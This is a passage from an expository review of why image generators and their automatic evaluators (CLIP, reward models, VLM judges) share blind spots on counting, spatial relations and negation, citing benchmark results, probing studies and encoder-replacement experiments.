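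Evidence from image generators suggests that a shared encoder explains only part of the shared errors. Tong and colleagues took 27 prompts from failures they had found through CLIP and gave them to two generators that use other encoders. DeepFloyd, which uses the text-only encoder T5, failed on 70.8% of them, and DALL-E 3, which uses a proprietary encoder, failed on 69.3%. The sample is small, and the researchers had chosen the prompts as illustrations. But if most of CLIP's failures also occur without CLIP, replacing the evaluator's encoder would leave much of the covariance in place. Similar training data or the difficulty of the prompts would have to explain what remained.

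A shared blind spot also limits what feedback can repair. Rajput and colleagues note that a system which learns only from rejected outputs never learns from the errors its evaluator accepts. Their theory predicts that the error rate remaining after training will roughly equal the initial share of outputs that are wrong but accepted. In the example above, training that removed every flaw the evaluator could detect, and no others, would reduce the generator's error rate from 28% to 13.3%, compared with 7.0% if the errors were independent. Rajput and colleagues could not confirm this floor on real models because their training made the models worse. They did observe false reassurance from the checker. In one run, the checker's estimate of the error rate stayed near 3% while the true rate ranged from 14% to 32%.

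## Benchmark tests of evaluators on counting, spatial relations and negation

Researchers look for an evaluator's blind spots by testing it on items with known answers, grouped by the skill each item requires. On these tests, CLIP and models derived from it usually detect when a caption mentions something that isn't in the picture, but they do little better than chance on spatial relations. VLMs do much better, although training them to predict human preferences can reduce this ability.

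### Holding the image constant

Su and colleagues give the evaluator one image with a true caption and a false one, and record how often it scores the true caption higher, where guessing would give 50%. Using the same image for both captions avoids a problem with tests that compare two generated pictures. If only one picture has the right number of apples, that picture might also be better lit, and an evaluator that rewards good lighting would then choose it without counting anything.

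To see why this removes differences in beauty, split the score of picture x for caption c into a(x), the picture's average score over all captions, and t(x,c), the part that depends on the caption. For a true caption c₊ and a false caption c₋,

$$r(x,c_+) - r(x,c_-) = [a(x)+t(x,c_+)] - [a(x)+t(x,c_-)] = t(x,c_+) - t(x,c_-)$$

The same picture appears on both sides, so a(x) cancels, and with it any general reward for sharpness or style.

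An evaluator that scores common phrases higher, whatever the picture shows, could do well on a test whose false captions sound odd. Winoground, one of the tests Su and colleagues used, guards against this. Each item has two pictures and two captions that arrange the same words differently, and each caption is true of only one picture. "A dog chasing a cat" and "a cat chasing a dog" would make such a pair. An evaluator that always favored one of these captions would be right for one picture and wrong for the other.

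### Accuracy by skill

The other tests in the table cover position and number. CV-Relation and CV-Count come from CVBench, a set of questions about images. WhatsUp tests where objects are, and CountBench tests counts of up to ten. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) describes one part of WhatsUp as 412 pictures, each showing two household objects and nothing else, with one object on, under, left of or right of the other. Guessing among all four relations gives 25%, but Su and colleagues offer only two captions at a time.

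The tests covered several widely used evaluators and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a VLM without preference training. The VLM's score was its probability of answering "Yes" when asked whether the picture was a good image of the caption. The table gives the percentage of items on which each model preferred the true caption.

| Evaluator | Winoground | CV-Relation | WhatsUp | CV-Count | CountBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
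| CLIP | 55.4 | 53.5 | 48.9 | 57.8 | 82.6 |
| ImageReward | 56.8 | 51.8 | 52.0 | 55.6 | 63.4 |
| PickScore | 54.6 | 51.7 | 50.6 | 52.8 | 73.8 |
| HPSv2 | 54.2 | 48.9 | 50.0 | 56.2 | 79.9 |
| VQAScore | 72.9 | 79.2 | 84.6 | 63.4 | 66.0 |
| HPSv3 | 66.9 | 79.1 | 85.9 | 62.7 | 87.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 83.4 | 89.2 | 97.0 | 70.5 | 85.9 |

CLIP scored 53.5% and 48.9% on the two spatial tests, close to what guessing would give. PickScore and HPSv2, the two fine-tuned versions of CLIP, also scored close to chance. These models do much better when the false caption names something that isn't in the image. On SugarCrepe, another fixed-image test, CLIP preferred the true caption 89.9% of the time when the false one added an object or attribute, and 71.9% when it swapped attributes between objects.

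CLIP scores 57.8% on CV-Count and 82.6% on CountBench. CountBench draws on web captions that state a number, such as "background photo of three light bulbs", so it probably favors pictures in which the number is prominent. The captions also come from LAION, and Kamath and colleagues shortened them to phrases like "3 light bulbs" partly because some models may have seen the exact pairs during training. The prominence of the number and exposure during training could each explain part of the gap. *Reinforcement Learning Meets Masked Generative Models* (2025) reports that CLIP consistently gave higher scores to prompts with the matching count, though it tested only ten prompts. Given this result and the CountBench score, the claim that CLIP cannot count is too strong.

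The choice of errors matters just as much when researchers hold the prompt constant and vary the picture. In *Who Evaluates the Evaluations?*, Saxon, Jahara and colleagues (2024) collected 165 sets of pictures. Each set had one prompt and pictures with increasing numbers of errors, and the test was whether evaluators ranked the pictures by error count. CLIPScore's average rank correlation was 0.71. The best VLM-based method, which used GPT-4V to answer a list of yes-or-no questions, reached 0.80, but several other VLM-based methods did no better than CLIPScore. Many of the errors were missing objects or wrong attributes, so CLIP's relatively good result is compatible with its failure on WhatsUp, where both captions name the same two objects.

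### Shared weights or shared captions

ImageReward, which is built on BLIP, fails on much the same tests as CLIP. Its accuracy is within about three points of CLIP's on Winoground, CV-Relation, WhatsUp and CV-Count. ImageReward did not inherit CLIP's weights, so at least part of the weakness must come from something else the two separately trained models share.

Kamath and colleagues propose that counts, spatial relations and negation have a common factor, which is that people tend to leave them out of captions. Someone who photographs a cat and a dog will write "a cat and a dog", because "a cat left of a dog" would wrongly imply that the arrangement matters. Exact counts take effort and seldom interest the reader. Countless objects are absent from any image, so a writer mentions one only when someone might expect to see it.

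To measure this, they searched caption collections for keywords such as "right of", then read 100 matches for each skill to see how many actually described the picture. In LAION-2B, a collection of two billion web captions, spatial keywords appeared in 0.3% of captions, and an estimated 0.1% described a visible spatial relation. The figures were 8.8% and 1.7% for counts, and 0.8% and 0.1% for negation. By comparison, the word "black" appeared in 3.2% of captions. In COCO, whose captions annotators wrote for the dataset, the estimates are higher for spatial relations (3.7%) and counts (10.4%), but still 0.1% for negation.

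If this account is right, two companies that train encoders on separate web collections can produce the same blind spot. Kamath and colleagues also found that models did not learn the missing skills from more data, greater size or captions translated from other languages. Fine-tuning on captions written to include the missing information did help, which is better evidence of a causal link than low frequencies alone. Captions are still unlikely to be the whole explanation, because CLIP's training task seldom requires a model to use a caption's word order.

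VQAScore's 84.6% on WhatsUp helps locate CLIPScore's failure. If Su and colleagues used VQAScore's standard model, CLIP-FlanT5, then VQAScore processed the images with CLIP's image encoder. In that case, the encoder preserves much of the information about position, and CLIPScore loses it in the caption's vector or when comparing single vectors. Kang and colleagues' experiment with separate tokens and image patches also supports this explanation. An evaluator can therefore have a blind spot for information that part of its encoder preserves.

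Evaluators with similar accuracies also do not necessarily make the same mistakes. Two models that guessed independently would both score about 50% on WhatsUp but agree on only half of the items. The table shows categories in which several evaluators are weak. If the generator is weak in those categories too, the evaluators can let many flawed pictures through, but the table does not show how often they err on the same items within a category.

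### What preference training does to a VLM

HPSv3 is much better than CLIP at spatial relations, but it trails Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which Su and colleagues identify as its base model. It trails by 16.6 points on Winoground, 11.0 on WhatsUp, 10.2 on CV-Relation, 7.8 on CV-Count, and between 17 and 24 on the three parts of SugarCrepe. HPSv3 is also worse than plain CLIP at noticing an added object or attribute in SugarCrepe (79.9% against 89.9%). CountBench is the only one of these benchmarks on which HPSv3 beats its base model, by about a point. But HPSv3 is better at predicting which of two pictures people preferred, with 66.8% accuracy on the ImageRewardDB dataset compared with 56.6% for the base model.

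Some of the difference between Qwen2.5-VL and HPSv3 may come from the base model rather than preference training, because HPSv3's developers name the older Qwen2-VL-7B as its base. The two models also produce their scores differently. Qwen2.5-VL uses the probability of "Yes", while HPSv3 uses a dedicated output trained on preferences.

Su and colleagues also trained Qwen3-2B on preference pairs alone and tested it before and after, so the base model is not in doubt. Its average over eight fixed-image tests fell from 85.4% to 78.4%, and its accuracy on WhatsUp fell from 91.2% to 73.2%. The same training lowered the average of SmolVLM2, a VLM of similar size but different design, from 76.1% to 69.4%. Preference training therefore erodes these skills, although the exact size of the loss in HPSv3 is uncertain.

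In the Qwen3-2B run, the vision encoder was frozen, and training changed only the last nine layers of the language model and a small output layer. The encoder gave the same information about each picture as before, but the reward model used it less well. Su and colleagues blame the preference pairs, which let a model predict people's choices from appearance alone.

Changing fewer parameters during training preserved only a little more of the visual skill, and blending the trained weights with the original ones did not help. Training the probability of "Yes" directly kept most of the skill but made preference predictions about two points less accurate than the standard method did. Su and colleagues had more success by adding fixed-image pairs to the training data.

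These errors first appear in the reward model, so a generator that reads prompts through the original VLM does not share them. Preference training may make the evaluator's errors more frequent but less correlated with the generator's. As the calculation of undetected flaws showed, the higher error rate can let more flaws through than the lower correlation prevents.

### Negation

CLIP scored 60.8% on Park and colleagues' face test. The score is balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on faces with the attribute and the accuracy on faces without it, so a model that always chose "wearing glasses" would score 50%. Park and colleagues also found negation words in 0.70% of LAION-400M captions. Kamath and colleagues' estimate of 0.1% for LAION-2B includes only negations that describe the picture, so it is closer to the share of captions from which a model could learn negation.

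Larger CLIP models handle negation no better than small ones. Park and colleagues tested two on VALSE, which shows one picture with two captions, one saying that an object is present and the other that it is absent. ViT-L/14 scored 66.9% and the smaller ViT-B/32 scored 71.0%, although ViT-L/14 is far better at sorting photographs into categories (73.4% against 62.0%). Both scored between 57% and 58% on the researchers' own test, NegRefCOCOg, which gives one negated description and two patches of the same photograph showing objects of the same kind. This resembles the comparison a reward model makes between two pictures for one prompt.

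Some older benchmarks cannot measure whether a model understands negation. Park and colleagues note that in CREPE Negate and CC-Neg, every caption with a negation is false. A model can therefore score well by rejecting any caption that contains "not", and a model without access to the images outperforms VLMs.

*When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* raises a different objection to retrieval tests, in which a model searches a collection for the picture that fits a negated caption. The paper examines NegBench, which has 5,000 photographs and marks only one as correct for each caption. Many others may fit just as well. For example, any tidy, unoccupied kitchen satisfies "the kitchen is clean and empty, with no person in sight". The standard score then counts good answers as errors. It can also fail to show that a fine-tuned model has collapsed and returns irrelevant pictures,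 such as a toilet for "a kitchen with no fridge".

The paper's alternative is to ask a VLM whether the retrieved picture shows the right scene and whether the excluded object is present. By the standard score, CLIP's first choice was right for 24% of captions. With Qwen3-VL-32B as the judge, 47.2% of first choices showed the right scene and 40.3% also left out the excluded object, so about 85% of the pictures with the right scene satisfied the negation. For three fine-tuned CLIP models, that share was between 85% and 89%. NegCLIP, the best of the three, led mainly because it found the right scene more often.

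The 85% figure does not show that CLIP understands negation either. Most photographs of a skate park contain no handbag, so a model that ignored "no handbag" would usually return an image without one anyway. Retrieval scores combine finding the scene with excluding the object. The two-question method separates these but does not measure how many exclusions were accidental. Tests that force a choice between a statement and its denial, such as the face test and VALSE, are more informative about whether a model understands negation.

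*NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) tested evaluators on negation in generated pictures. Three annotators labeled each of 600 pictures by answering a question about every object and every requirement, and disagreements were settled by majority vote. To limit accidental success, the prompts negate something that could plausibly appear, and the picture must still contain the object described, so a picture without a bench fails "a non-wooden bench".

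Six similarity and reward scores agreed only weakly with the human labels, and Elfatairy and colleagues conclude that such scores cannot be used to determine whether a negated requirement holds. VLM judges did much better, but their verdicts depended on the wording of the questions. Agreement is given as Cohen's κ, where 0 is chance level and 100 is perfect. Qwen3-VL-32B reached 74.3 when asked about each requirement in positive form ("is the bench wooden?", with "no" as the right answer), 66.5 when asked in negated form, and 48.2 when asked about the whole prompt at once. All eight judges scored lower on negated questions than on positive ones, by 1.3 to 18.8 points.

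This result is a bigger problem for VQAScore and similar methods than for the two-question method, although Elfatairy and colleagues present it as a problem for the latter. VQAScore and similar methods ask about the prompt as written, which leaves the negation inside the question. The two-question method asks whether the excluded object is present and expects the answer "no", and judges do best on questions in this positive form.

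The published precision, recall and κ imply that about a third of the pictures were correct. They also imply an estimated miss rate (the share of wrong pictures accepted) of about 8% for Qwen3-VL-32B, asked in positive form, and about 16% for VQAScore, asked the same separate questions.

### VLM judges on deliberately flawed images

Judges miss far more errors when they aren't told what to check. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of over 4,000 items covering 40 kinds of deliberate error. Some items are written answers about images, and the others are generated images. For the generated images, they used Gemini-3-Pro-Image to produce a good image for each of 750 prompts and then to edit in a specific error. Human reviewers checked the results. The items include 84 with added or missing objects, 86 with a changed position, and 82 that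 break an explicit condition, such as by showing a car in a scene that should have none.

The table shows the percentage of flawed images that each judge failed to mark down. In single scoring, a failure means the flawed image received the same score as the good one. In pairwise comparison, it means the judge did not clearly choose the good image. When the judge was also shown the good image as a reference, it means the flawed one still received a perfect score.

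| Method of judging | Gemini-3.1-Pro | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 46.2 | 53.6 | 53.1 | 54.8 |
| Separate scores by criterion, with a rubric | 32.1 | 34.3 | 37.9 | 47.7 |
| Pairwise, by criterion | 17.7 | 24.4 | 23.6 | 25.9 |
| Good picture as reference | 21.7 | 30.0 | 27.9 | 27.8 |

Even these figures may overstate how well single scores detect errors. Khan and colleagues also included harmless edits, which should leave the score unchanged. When the judges gave one overall score, harmless edits changed it in 32% to 45% of cases, and real errors changed it in 45% to 54%. The difference for each judge was 8 to 14 percentage points. Many apparent detections may therefore be ordinary variation in the score, although an edit that reviewers considered harmless could also have made a picture slightly worse.

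Khan and colleagues had another model read the explanations that accompanied Gemini's scores, and some explanations mentioned the error although the score did not reflect it. A better encoder would not fix such cases. More reasoning did not reliably help either, since a medium reasoning budget worked better than a high one when judges scored images one at a time. The large differences between methods of judging show that the encoder is only one influence on the miss rate. The judges date from early 2026, and newer models may do better.

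### Typical but wrong images

Roy, Bhatia and Eger (2026), in *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics*, found that some evaluators chose a wrong picture over a right one well over half the time. An evaluator that simply ignores the error should choose each about equally often, if nothing else separates the pictures. Their benchmark, ProtoBias, uses prompts such as "An animal stands near a pond with exactly two bamboo stalks in the background." The correct picture shows an unusual animal, such as a penguin, and the right number of stalks. The wrong picture shows a typical animal and changes the count, color, size or position of the extra object. Other items apply the same contrast to household objects and vehicles, or to social stereotypes about people.

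CLIPScore failed on 71.6% of the pairs and PickScore on 70.2%. VQAScore and GPT-4o failed on more than 45%, and GPT-5 on 24.1%. Human annotators, who rated a smaller sample, preferred the correct picture every time. When CLIPScore was wrong about animals, it favored the wrong picture by an average of 0.25, more than the 0.19 by which it favored the correct picture when it was right. Roy and colleagues count ties as failures, and all of GPT-5's failures on animals and objects were ties, since its average margin in those cases was zero.

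CLIPScore's result does not necessarily mean that it rewards wrong counts, because the pictures in each pair also differ in typicality. An evaluator that cannot distinguish two stalks from three, but scores a robin higher than a penguin for the word "animal", will regularly score the wrong picture higher. Used as a reward, it would push a generator toward typical animals. Counts would suffer only if more typical pictures tended to have more errors, as they do by design in this benchmark.

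The way ProtoBias was built also shows how a shared blind spot can enter a benchmark. FLUX.1-schnell generated the pictures, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B removed those that did not match their prompts. If FLUX drew three stalks where the prompt asked for two and Qwen missed the error, the picture would stay in the benchmark with the wrong label. Roy and colleagues inspected the images and had people rate 300 image-text pairs, which limits this risk for the sample but cannot rule out scattered errors in the rest.

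### From evaluators to generators

Tests of evaluators alone estimate the evaluator's miss rate on errors that researchers selected, but they do not measure how often a generator makes the mistakes its evaluator overlooks. If a generator always placed objects correctly, CLIP's failure on WhatsUp would do no harm. CLIP's low accuracy on CV-Count is also weak evidence about Stable Diffusion, which doesn't use CLIP's image encoder. The errors in *Seeing Isn't Believing* are particularly unsuitable for estimating how often generators make such mistakes, because an image model was instructed to introduce them. Gemini-3.1-Pro's relatively low failure rate on pictures edited by another Gemini model is therefore no evidence that it would catch the mistakes such a model makes unintentionally.

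*NegT2IBench* comes closer to a joint test because it applies related prompts to both generators and evaluators. Elfatairy and colleagues ran eleven generator configurations on 4,800 prompts, and nine scored lower on a single negated requirement than on a single positive one. Accuracy on color fell from 85.0% for positive requirements to 31.3% for negated ones. In 41.5% of all failed requirements, the picture showed what the prompt ruled out. The generators included Stable Diffusion 1.5, which encodes prompts with CLIP, and Qwen-Image and FLUX.2, which encode them with VLMs. Generators and similarity-based evaluators are thus weak on the same kind of prompt, but the weakness extends to generators that do not use CLIP. Agreement figures that pool all 600 labeled pictures also cannot show whether an evaluator misses more of the errors made by a generator with the same encoder.

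## Tracing encoder failures into generated images

If a generator's mistakes come from its text encoder, researchers should be able to predict them without generating images, by looking for prompts that the encoder confuses. Tong and colleagues tried this in 2023 with a system called MultiMon. It predicted failures well in generators that use CLIP, but most of the prompts they tried on other generators also failed.

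### How MultiMon finds failures

MultiMon looks for prompts that differ in meaning but have nearly the same CLIP vector, assuming that a generator will get at least one of them wrong. This assumption holds for prompts that contradict each other, but not for all prompts that differ in meaning, since a picture of an orange cat is right for both "a cat" and "an orange cat".

MultiMon searched 616,767 captions from COCO and 157,351 sentences from SNLI, a dataset for testing language understanding. It discarded pairs whose embeddings from DistilRoBERTa, a text-only model, had a cosine similarity above 0.7, because these might be paraphrases. From the remaining pairs, it took the 150 with the most similar CLIP embeddings.

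GPT-4 then described the patterns in these pairs. Across both collections, it listed 14 types of failure, including negation, numbers, spatial relations, "few" against "many", and swapped roles, as in "the cat chases the dog" and "the dog chases the cat". Without the pairs, GPT-4 produced only two of the 14, so the list mostly reflects CLIP's behavior rather than GPT-4's prior knowledge of such models.

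GPT-4 next wrote 82 new pairs for each type, such as "a painting with six birds" and "a painting with eleven birds". MultiMon found a CLIP similarity above 0.88 in all the negation pairs, 89.6% of the spatial pairs and 72.0% of the number pairs, but in only 35.3% of the pairs for attributes such as color and 1.2% of those for words with several meanings. Some of GPT-4's descriptions therefore poorly predicted what CLIP confuses.

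Up to this point the method uses only text. Tong and colleagues then gave 100 of the new pairs to image generators, choosing at random for each pair among Midjourney 5.1 and three versions of Stable Diffusion. Two of the researchers labeled the pictures without knowing which method had produced the prompts. A pair failed if at least one of its pictures did not match its own prompt.

By this standard, 80% of MultiMon's pairs failed, compared with 20% of 100 baseline pairs. The baseline started from random COCO pairs instead of pairs that CLIP confuses, and otherwise followed the same steps. The failure rate rose with CLIP similarity and jumped to 65% at 0.88, so Tong and colleagues set the threshold there.

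The failure rate for pairs can be higher than the error rate for single pictures. A generator that produced the same picture for both prompts would fail every pair, even if half of its pictures were right. The results therefore imply that 40% to 80% of individual pictures were wrong for MultiMon's prompts, and 10% to 20% for the baseline.

The baseline also differs from MultiMon's prompts in more than CLIP similarity. One of its pairs was "a woman painting a beautiful landscape" and "a beautiful landscape painting on a wall", which involves no count, negation or reversal of roles. Some of the gap between 80% and 20% may exist because MultiMon's prompts are harder. A better control would use counts and negations that CLIP separates well, but the study has none. Prompt difficulty may also explain some of the rise in failures with similarity, since negations had the highest average similarity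 of any type (0.952).

### The same prompts without CLIP

There is a serious possibility that the generators failed because the prompts were difficult. DeepFloyd, which uses T5, and DALL-E 3 each failed on about 70% of the paper's 27 example prompts, within the 40–80% range for the CLIP-based generators.

The comparison is still loose. The 27 prompts were in the paper because a CLIP-based system had visibly failed on them, so they were probably harder than MultiMon's average prompt. Nobody generated new images for them with Stable Diffusion and labeled those the same way, so it is impossible to tell how much lower the failure rate is without CLIP, or whether it is lower at all.

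Tong and colleagues repeated the search with T5 in place of CLIP and found eight types of failure, including negation and swapped roles. Two of these types did not appear in the search with CLIP. T5 confused pronouns, such as "he" and "they", and times of day, such as sunrise and midnight. In the examples they show, prompts of these two types failed on DeepFloyd but not on Stable Diffusion XL, which uses CLIP.

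These failures are better evidence than the 80% figure that the encoder matters, because a prompt that was hard for every generator would have failed on both DeepFloyd and Stable Diffusion XL. But they are only a few selected pictures, without failure rates. The two models also differ in design and training data, so something other than T5 could explain the difference.

### Weights, data or difficulty

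A generator and an evaluator may fail on the same prompts because they share an encoder's weights, because they learned from similar captions, or because the task is hard for any current model. All three explanations may be partly right, but they lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | With a separately trained encoder | With training data that covers the missing skill | In the encoder's vectors |
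|---|---|---|---|
| Shared weights | Different prompts fail | Little improves until the encoder itself changes | The distinction is missing or weak |
| Similar training data | The same skills fail | Failures decrease | The distinction may be missing, or present but unused |
| Hard prompts | The same prompts fail | Many failures remain | The distinction may be present |

Similar training data or hard prompts could explain the results on DeepFloyd and DALL-E 3, while shared weights could explain the failures found only with T5. Tong and colleagues suggest that encoders' training data may have common gaps.

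Vatsa, Bharati and Singh (2026) survey failures on negation, counting and spatial relations in *Right Looks, Wrong Reasons*, and put more weight on the difficulty of the tasks themselves. They argue that a transformer's attention processes everything in parallel and has no step that counts objects one at a time. If so, a generator and a VLM judge could both miscount without sharing weights or data. But they also attribute failures to the scarcity of negation in captions, and do not measure how much each cause contributes.

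### What probes recover from text vectors

A probe is a small model that researchers train to extract specific information from an encoder's vectors. If the probe succeeds, the information is there, but a failure may mean either that the information is missing or that the probe can't extract it.

In *Text encoders bottleneck compositionality in contrastive vision-language models*, Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023) trained a decoder to reconstruct a caption from its single pooled vector. They trained it on about three million web captions and tested it on 18,100 new prompts. The table shows the percentage of these prompts it reproduced word for word. RoBERTa-CLIP is a CLIP model whose text encoder was first trained on ordinary text, and Sentence-BERT is a text-only encoder.

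| Type of prompt | CLIP ViT-L/14 | RoBERTa-CLIP | Sentence-BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| "an orange cat" | 81.8 | 17.0 | 91.8 |
| "a cat to the left of a dog" | 17.8 | 34.0 | 44.8 |
| "two cats" | 3.0 | 0.7 | 37.3 |
| "two cats and four dogs" | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| "a cat that is not yawning" | 7.8 | 58.4 | 19.4 |

A single vector can hold most of this information. When Kamath and colleagues trained a T5 encoder to preserve captions, the decoder reproduced 92.9% of the prompts that contained no counts or negations. RoBERTa-CLIP's result on negation suggests that learning from ordinary text, where "not" is common, helps an encoder preserve negation.

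The low figures exaggerate what CLIP loses, because the scoring is strict. For example, the decoder turned "three shrimps" into "three of shrimp", which keeps the number but counts as a failure. It reproduced only 33.0% of even simple prompts like "a cat" from CLIP ViT-L/14, often because it added details.

To test whether the lost information matters when matching captions to images, Kamath and colleagues collected 600 pairs of photographs whose captions differ by one word, such as "left" and "right". CLIP passed only if it scored each caption higher with its own photograph than with the other one, which guessing would achieve 25% of the time. CLIP ViT-L/14 passed on 41% of the pairs for which the decoder had recovered both captions, by human judgment. It passed on only 4% of the pairs for which the decoder had garbled at least one caption. That is far below chance, probably because a model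 that gives two captions nearly the same vector tends to match both to the same photograph.

Kamath and colleagues conclude that a caption must be recoverable for CLIP to match it to the right picture, but that recoverability is not enough. The link between recovery and matching may partly reflect the mix of captions, since captions with spatial relations did badly on both tests and those with adjectives did well. Because the experiment tests the pooled vector, it explains errors by CLIPScore more directly than errors by Stable Diffusion, which reads a separate vector for each token.

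Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Skews in the Phenomenon Space Hinder Generalization in Text-to-Image Generation*, probed those token vectors using captions that put one object above another, such as "a book is on top of a cup". They trained a small classifier to predict from a noun's vector whether that object was at the top or the bottom, using 170 nouns for training and 30 others for testing. With T5, accuracy on the new nouns was between 93.1% and 99.8%, depending on the size of T5 and of the classifier. With CLIP, it was about 74%, and at most 75% even on the training nouns.

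CLIP's reading order probably explains the 75% limit. The vector for "book" cannot reflect the words after it, so the classifier has to guess the first object's position and is right half the time. If it always gets the second object right, its overall accuracy is 75%. If so, CLIP encodes the relation, but only in the later tokens, and a generator that reads the whole sequence could still use it. Chang and colleagues instead interpret the result as a more basic weakness in how CLIP represents position. They also found that small generators learned spatial relations more slowly with CLIP than with T5, which would fit either interpretation.

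### Changing the vectors or the training data

In *Improving Compositional Attribute Binding in Text-to-Image Generative Models via Enhanced Text Embeddings*, Zarei, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) tested whether Stable Diffusion 1.4 could draw difficult prompts if it received better vectors for them. They froze the network that draws the picture and collected good pictures for prompts such as "a red book and a yellow table". For each prompt, they adjusted the vectors until the network could remove noise from those pictures as accurately as possible, then generated new pictures from the adjusted vectors.

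The share of correct colors, as estimated by a question-answering model, rose from 0.36 to 0.75. Scores rose from 0.43 to 0.73 for textures and from 0.36 to 0.59 for shapes. The network could therefore put colors on the right objects much more often than it did with CLIP's vectors. But the vectors that replaced CLIP's were fitted to pictures, so they may contain details of layout that no encoder could work out from the prompt.

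Zarei and colleagues partly answer this objection with a single linear layer that corrects the vectors of any prompt. This layer also improved the scores, though by much less. A similar layer helped DeepFloyd as well, so CLIP is not the only encoder whose vectors can be improved. These experiments concern colors, textures and shapes, and the results may not carry over to counts or negation.

Chang and colleagues did the reverse, keeping the encoder fixed and changing the generator's training pictures. They trained small generators, with T5 as the encoder, on pictures of two icons, one above the other, and tested them on new combinations. When every icon had appeared equally often at the top and the bottom, the generators placed the icons in new combinations perfectly. When some icons had appeared in only one position, accuracy never reached 100%, and with few icons it stayed below 50%.

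The pattern was similar for photographs of pairs of household objects. In three training sets of similar coverage, every object appeared on both the left and the right. Accuracy on new pairs was 10.2% with the least balanced set, 28.5% with the next and 48.6% when each object appeared equally often on both sides. In a sample of the generated pictures, the most common result was the correct objects in the wrong order (41.9%).

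T5 encodes which object goes where, as the probes showed, so a better text encoder would probably not have corrected these pictures. CLIPScore could still miss the error, judging only 37% of cases correctly in this setting, although the generators contained no part of CLIP. The generators were tiny, and the photographs showed only 15 different objects, so the size of the effect may not carry over to commercial systems. But the experiment shows that the generator's own training data can produce errors that resemble an encoder failure.

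### Failure rates in 2025 and 2026

Recent generators still make these errors, at rates that depend heavily on the prompts. In *FineGRAIN*, Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues (2025) wrote 25 to 30 difficult prompts for each of 27 kinds of failure and had people judge the pictures from five open generators. All five generators failed every counting prompt, such as "exactly two red apples and precisely three yellow bananas". Success rates ranged from 10% for Stable Diffusion XL to 50% for FLUX on spatial relations, and from 18% to 46% on negation.

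The differences between generators have no simple relationship to their text encoders. FLUX, which relies mainly on T5, did much better on spatial relations than Stable Diffusion XL, which uses only CLIP to encode prompts. But FLUX did worse on negation, succeeding 25% of the time compared with 46% for Stable Diffusion XL.

Elfatairy and colleagues found a similar reversal in October 2026 with newer generators that use VLMs. On prompts with one positive requirement, such as "a red cup", FLUX.2-dev was right 76.3% of the time, Qwen-Image 67.5% and Stable Diffusion 1.5 36.1%. With one negated requirement, the figures were 42.6%, 35.2% and 44.1%. Stable Diffusion 1.5's higher score may not reflect a better understanding of negation, because a generator that often fails to make a cup red will satisfy "a non-red cup" by accident. With two positive and two negated requirements, none of the eleven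 configurations exceeded 8.4%.

The strongest commercial generators do better when a prompt contains only one rule. *LogicVal* (Abraham, Alirezaie and Rahnama, 2026) tested generators on prompts for scenes of three to nine cubes, spheres and cylinders that obeyed a logical rule, such as "every cube object has a sphere object behind it". Two of the researchers marked the objects in each picture, and a program checked the rule. Gemini-3-Pro-Image satisfied 85% of prompts with one rule, and GPT-Image-2, at a low-quality setting, satisfied 58%. FLUX.1-dev and Qwen-Image stayed below 4%, even after training on similar scenes.

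Many of GPT-Image-2's failures were counting errors. Every prompt also stated the total number of objects, and when the researchers ignored that number, the model's success rate rose to 83%. About half of Qwen-Image's pictures contained deformed objects, which explains many of its failures.

Adding rules lowered Gemini's success rate to 48% with three rules and 20% with six. If it satisfied each rule independently 85% of the time, the rates would be about 61% and 38%. The lower observed rates fit the claim by Vatsa and colleagues that requirements interfere with one another, but GPT-Image-2's 20% success rate with three rules is what independence would predict. The comparison is rough because there were only 25 prompts for each number of rules.

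Abraham and colleagues also tested how well automatic evaluators separated correct pictures from incorrect ones, using a measure on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. Two methods that query GPT-4o scored between 0.80 and 0.92 on pictures from the open generators, but only between 0.54 and 0.68 on those from GPT-Image-2 and Gemini. The high scores rest on very few correct pictures. The open generators made obvious mistakes, such as leaving out objects, whereas the commercial ones made subtler errors, such as reversing a relation. Rajput and colleagues similarly found that miss rates rose with stronger generators of math solutions.

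A small overall bias can also hide a high miss rate. In *Verifier Choice is a Benchmark Design Variable* (2026), a November study of counting, people judged 79.3% of 2,280 generated pictures correct. Gemma3n-E4B, a small VLM that counted the objects without being told the requested number, accepted 83.5%, but the two verdicts agreed on just 82.9% of the pictures. These figures imply that the VLM accepted about half of the pictures that people rejected. It also rejected some correct pictures, which offset most of those misses in the overall score.

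## Experiments that replace the encoder

A generator and its encoder may fail on the same prompts simply because those prompts are hard. Replacing only the encoder keeps the difficulty of the prompts constant, so if the pictures improve, the old encoder caused at least part of the failure.

Researchers have replaced the text encoder in two ways. Some put a new encoder into a finished generator and leave everything else unchanged. The image network was trained on the old encoder's vectors, so a better encoder can produce worse results just because its vectors are different. Others train a separate generator for each encoder. Each image network can then learn to use whatever its encoder provides, but the comparison is fair only if the training data and the rest of the training setup stay the same.

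### Encoders trained on negation

Park and colleagues retrained CLIP's text encoder on captions containing negations that are true of the picture, to make NegationCLIP. For most of these captions, they gave a language model a COCO caption and had it name an object that was likely to be in the photograph. If a VLM confirmed that the object was absent, the language model added its absence to the caption, which gave 147,000 pairs. Another 82,000 came from questions about photographs that had been answered "no", which also cover actions and attributes. They kept the image encoder frozen, so the new text vectors had to match the same image vectors as before. This kept the new vectors similar enough to the old ones for Stable Diffusion to use them without retraining.

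ChatGPT wrote 107 test prompts, such as "a dog not running", and each generator made five pictures per prompt. A VLM called mPLUG then answered two questions about each picture, such as whether it showed a dog and whether the dog was running. The picture scored 1 if the answers were "yes" and "no", respectively, and 0 otherwise. The table also gives scores on TIFA, a test of how well pictures match prompts in general.

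| Generator | Text encoder | Negation score | TIFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | CLIP | 0.295 | 0.786 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | CoN-CLIP | 0.243 | 0.783 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | NegationCLIP | 0.449 | 0.790 |
| SDXL | CLIP | 0.308 | 0.849 |
| SDXL | NegationCLIP | 0.421 | 0.802 |

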